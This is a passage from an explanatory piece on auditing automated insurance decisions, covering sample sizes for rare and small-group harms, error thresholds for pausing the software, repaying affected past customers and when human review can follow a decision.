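A limit of 1% still allows up to 1,000 errors a year at an insurer that makes 100,000 such decisions. The rule holds only if auditors catch every error in their sample. If they catch only 60%, the limit after 300 cases with no errors found is 5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7%. Auditors who read only the file will miss underpayments like Ruth's.

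### Rare harms and small groups

A single random sample of all automated decisions gives auditors almost no information about the rare decisions that could do the most harm. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, and 300 of them are denials of disability benefits. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about one disability denial on average, and would have a 41% chance of containing none. The insurer could then report a clean audit even though nobody had checked a disability denial. Because these denials are few and can do serious harm, auditors should examine all 300.

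Small groups of customers cause the same difficulty. If 2% of customers ask for large-print letters, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Six clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group. (The 3/n shortcut, which is inaccurate for very small samples, gives 50%.) To lower that limit to 1%, auditors need about 300 clean cases from that group alone.

An average denial rate can hide large differences between groups. In the nursing facility figures, insurers denied 12% of all requests, but 40% of those from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of those from everyone else. Some of this gap may have a medical reason. The inspector general's earlier audit could not have settled the question, because it found too few wrong denials to project its results even by type of treatment. Auditors have to decide which groups to study before they draw the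 sample.

### Monitoring and a level at which automation stops

Audits take weeks, so insurers also need signals that arrive sooner. Complaints are useful if the insurer counts them per 1,000 decisions of each type and reads what they are about. Few complaints may mean that there were few errors, or that customers didn't understand the decision letter. Ruth's insurer can check photo estimates against repair bills for model drift, and it can also compare denial and appeal rates between groups of customers. A gap between groups doesn't prove unfair treatment, but auditors can use it to decide where to draw the next sample.

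The insurer should decide in advance what result will stop the automation. Suppose software denies 1,000 small baggage claims a month, and the insurer accepts an error rate of 4%. Auditors re-examine 200 denials a month and expect about eight errors. The insurer sets the limit at 15:

| True error rate | Chance of 15 or more errors in a month's sample |
|---|---|
| 4%, as expected | 1.5% |
| 8%, twice the accepted rate | 64% |

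With this limit, a system working as expected would be stopped by mistake about once every five or six years. If the error rate doubled, the chance of a stop within two months would be 87%. A limit of ten errors would stop a faulty system sooner, but it would also stop one working as expected in more than one month in four, and managers would soon ignore it.

When an insurer stops its software, adjusters have to take over the cases. At 20 files a day, reviewing 1,000 denials a month takes 50 working days, or between two and three full-time adjusters. An insurer that has cut those jobs can't really stop its software, even if its policy requires it to. Waiting for 15 errors before pausing the software is also far too slow where each error could make someone lose their home. For disability benefits, one wrong denial caused by the software is reason enough to pause it and find out why.

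### Finding and paying past customers

Once an insurer finds a fault, it should look for everyone the fault has affected. In one case from the inspector general's audit, an insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider. The provider therefore appeared to be outside the plan's network, and the insurer refused to pay $108. The insurer noticed the mistake only when the auditors asked for the file. It then paid the claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 others.

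To search like this, an insurer needs records of the data and model version used for each decision. It can then find when the fault began, rerun every decision since then with the corrected model, and list the people whose result changes. This is easy for Ruth's city factor. If 100,000 city drivers overpaid €60 a year for three years, the insurer owes them €18 million plus interest.

The insurer should pay this money without waiting for customers to claim it, and should include drivers who have since left. In KFF's 2023 survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. If one driver in ten claimed the money, the insurer would pay €1.8 million and keep €16.2 million. Under the corrected model, some customers will also turn out to have paid too little. The insurer shouldn't bill them for the difference, because they accepted its price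 in good faith.

Rerunning the model doesn't help when the relevant fact was never in the data. Ruth's insurer would have to write to customers with similar damage and ask for the garage's bill. If a wrong decision had further consequences, such as a bank charge after a missed benefit payment, the insurer also has to ask about those, because repaying the original sum won't cover them.

### Which decisions can wait for later review

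The rule for when a review is worth its cost assumed that a wrong denial costs the customer the full loss, L. If customers can get some errors corrected later, an earlier review prevents less harm. Let r be the share of wrong denials that the insurer later corrects, and W the harm that remains even then, such as the wait and the paperwork. The benefit of reviewing beforehand becomes:

p·d·[(1 − r)·L + r·W]

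For the €3,000 denial, with the 21% from the Medicare Advantage audit and €100 for W:

0.04 × 0.6 × (0.79 × €3,000 + 0.21 × €100) ≈ €57

The review costs €39.40, so it is still worth doing. Later correction could replace it only if the insurer corrected about 47% of its wrong denials, more than twice the share in the audit. An insurer might reach that share (r) by giving clear reasons, offering a one-click appeal and searching for similar cases itself, but it would have to measure r before reassigning the reviewers.

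When a loss is small and reversible, human review can wait until after the decision. Reviewing a €150 baggage denial beforehand isn't worth the cost even if nobody ever corrects the errors, so audits and an easy appeal are the customer's main protection. Review of a €60 premium error can also wait, since the insurer can refund it in full. For some claims, such as Ruth's repair, later review is better because more evidence is available by then.

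When care is urgent, the delay itself causes the harm, so W is nearly as large as L and a successful appeal recovers very little. Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial waited about six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Many had to stay in hospital while they waited, and some plans charge patients for each day there.

A person also needs to review a decision to end a customer's income or cover before it takes effect, because an appeal may come too late. A claimant can lose a flat before an appeal succeeds, and a driver whose insurer wrongly cancels a policy may have to stop driving to work. Because these decisions end something the customer already has, the insurer can keep the benefit or policy going until the appeal is over as well. For a disability benefit of €1,500 a month, a two-month appeal costs the insurer €3,000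 if the denial proves correct. This gives the insurer a reason to decide appeals quickly.
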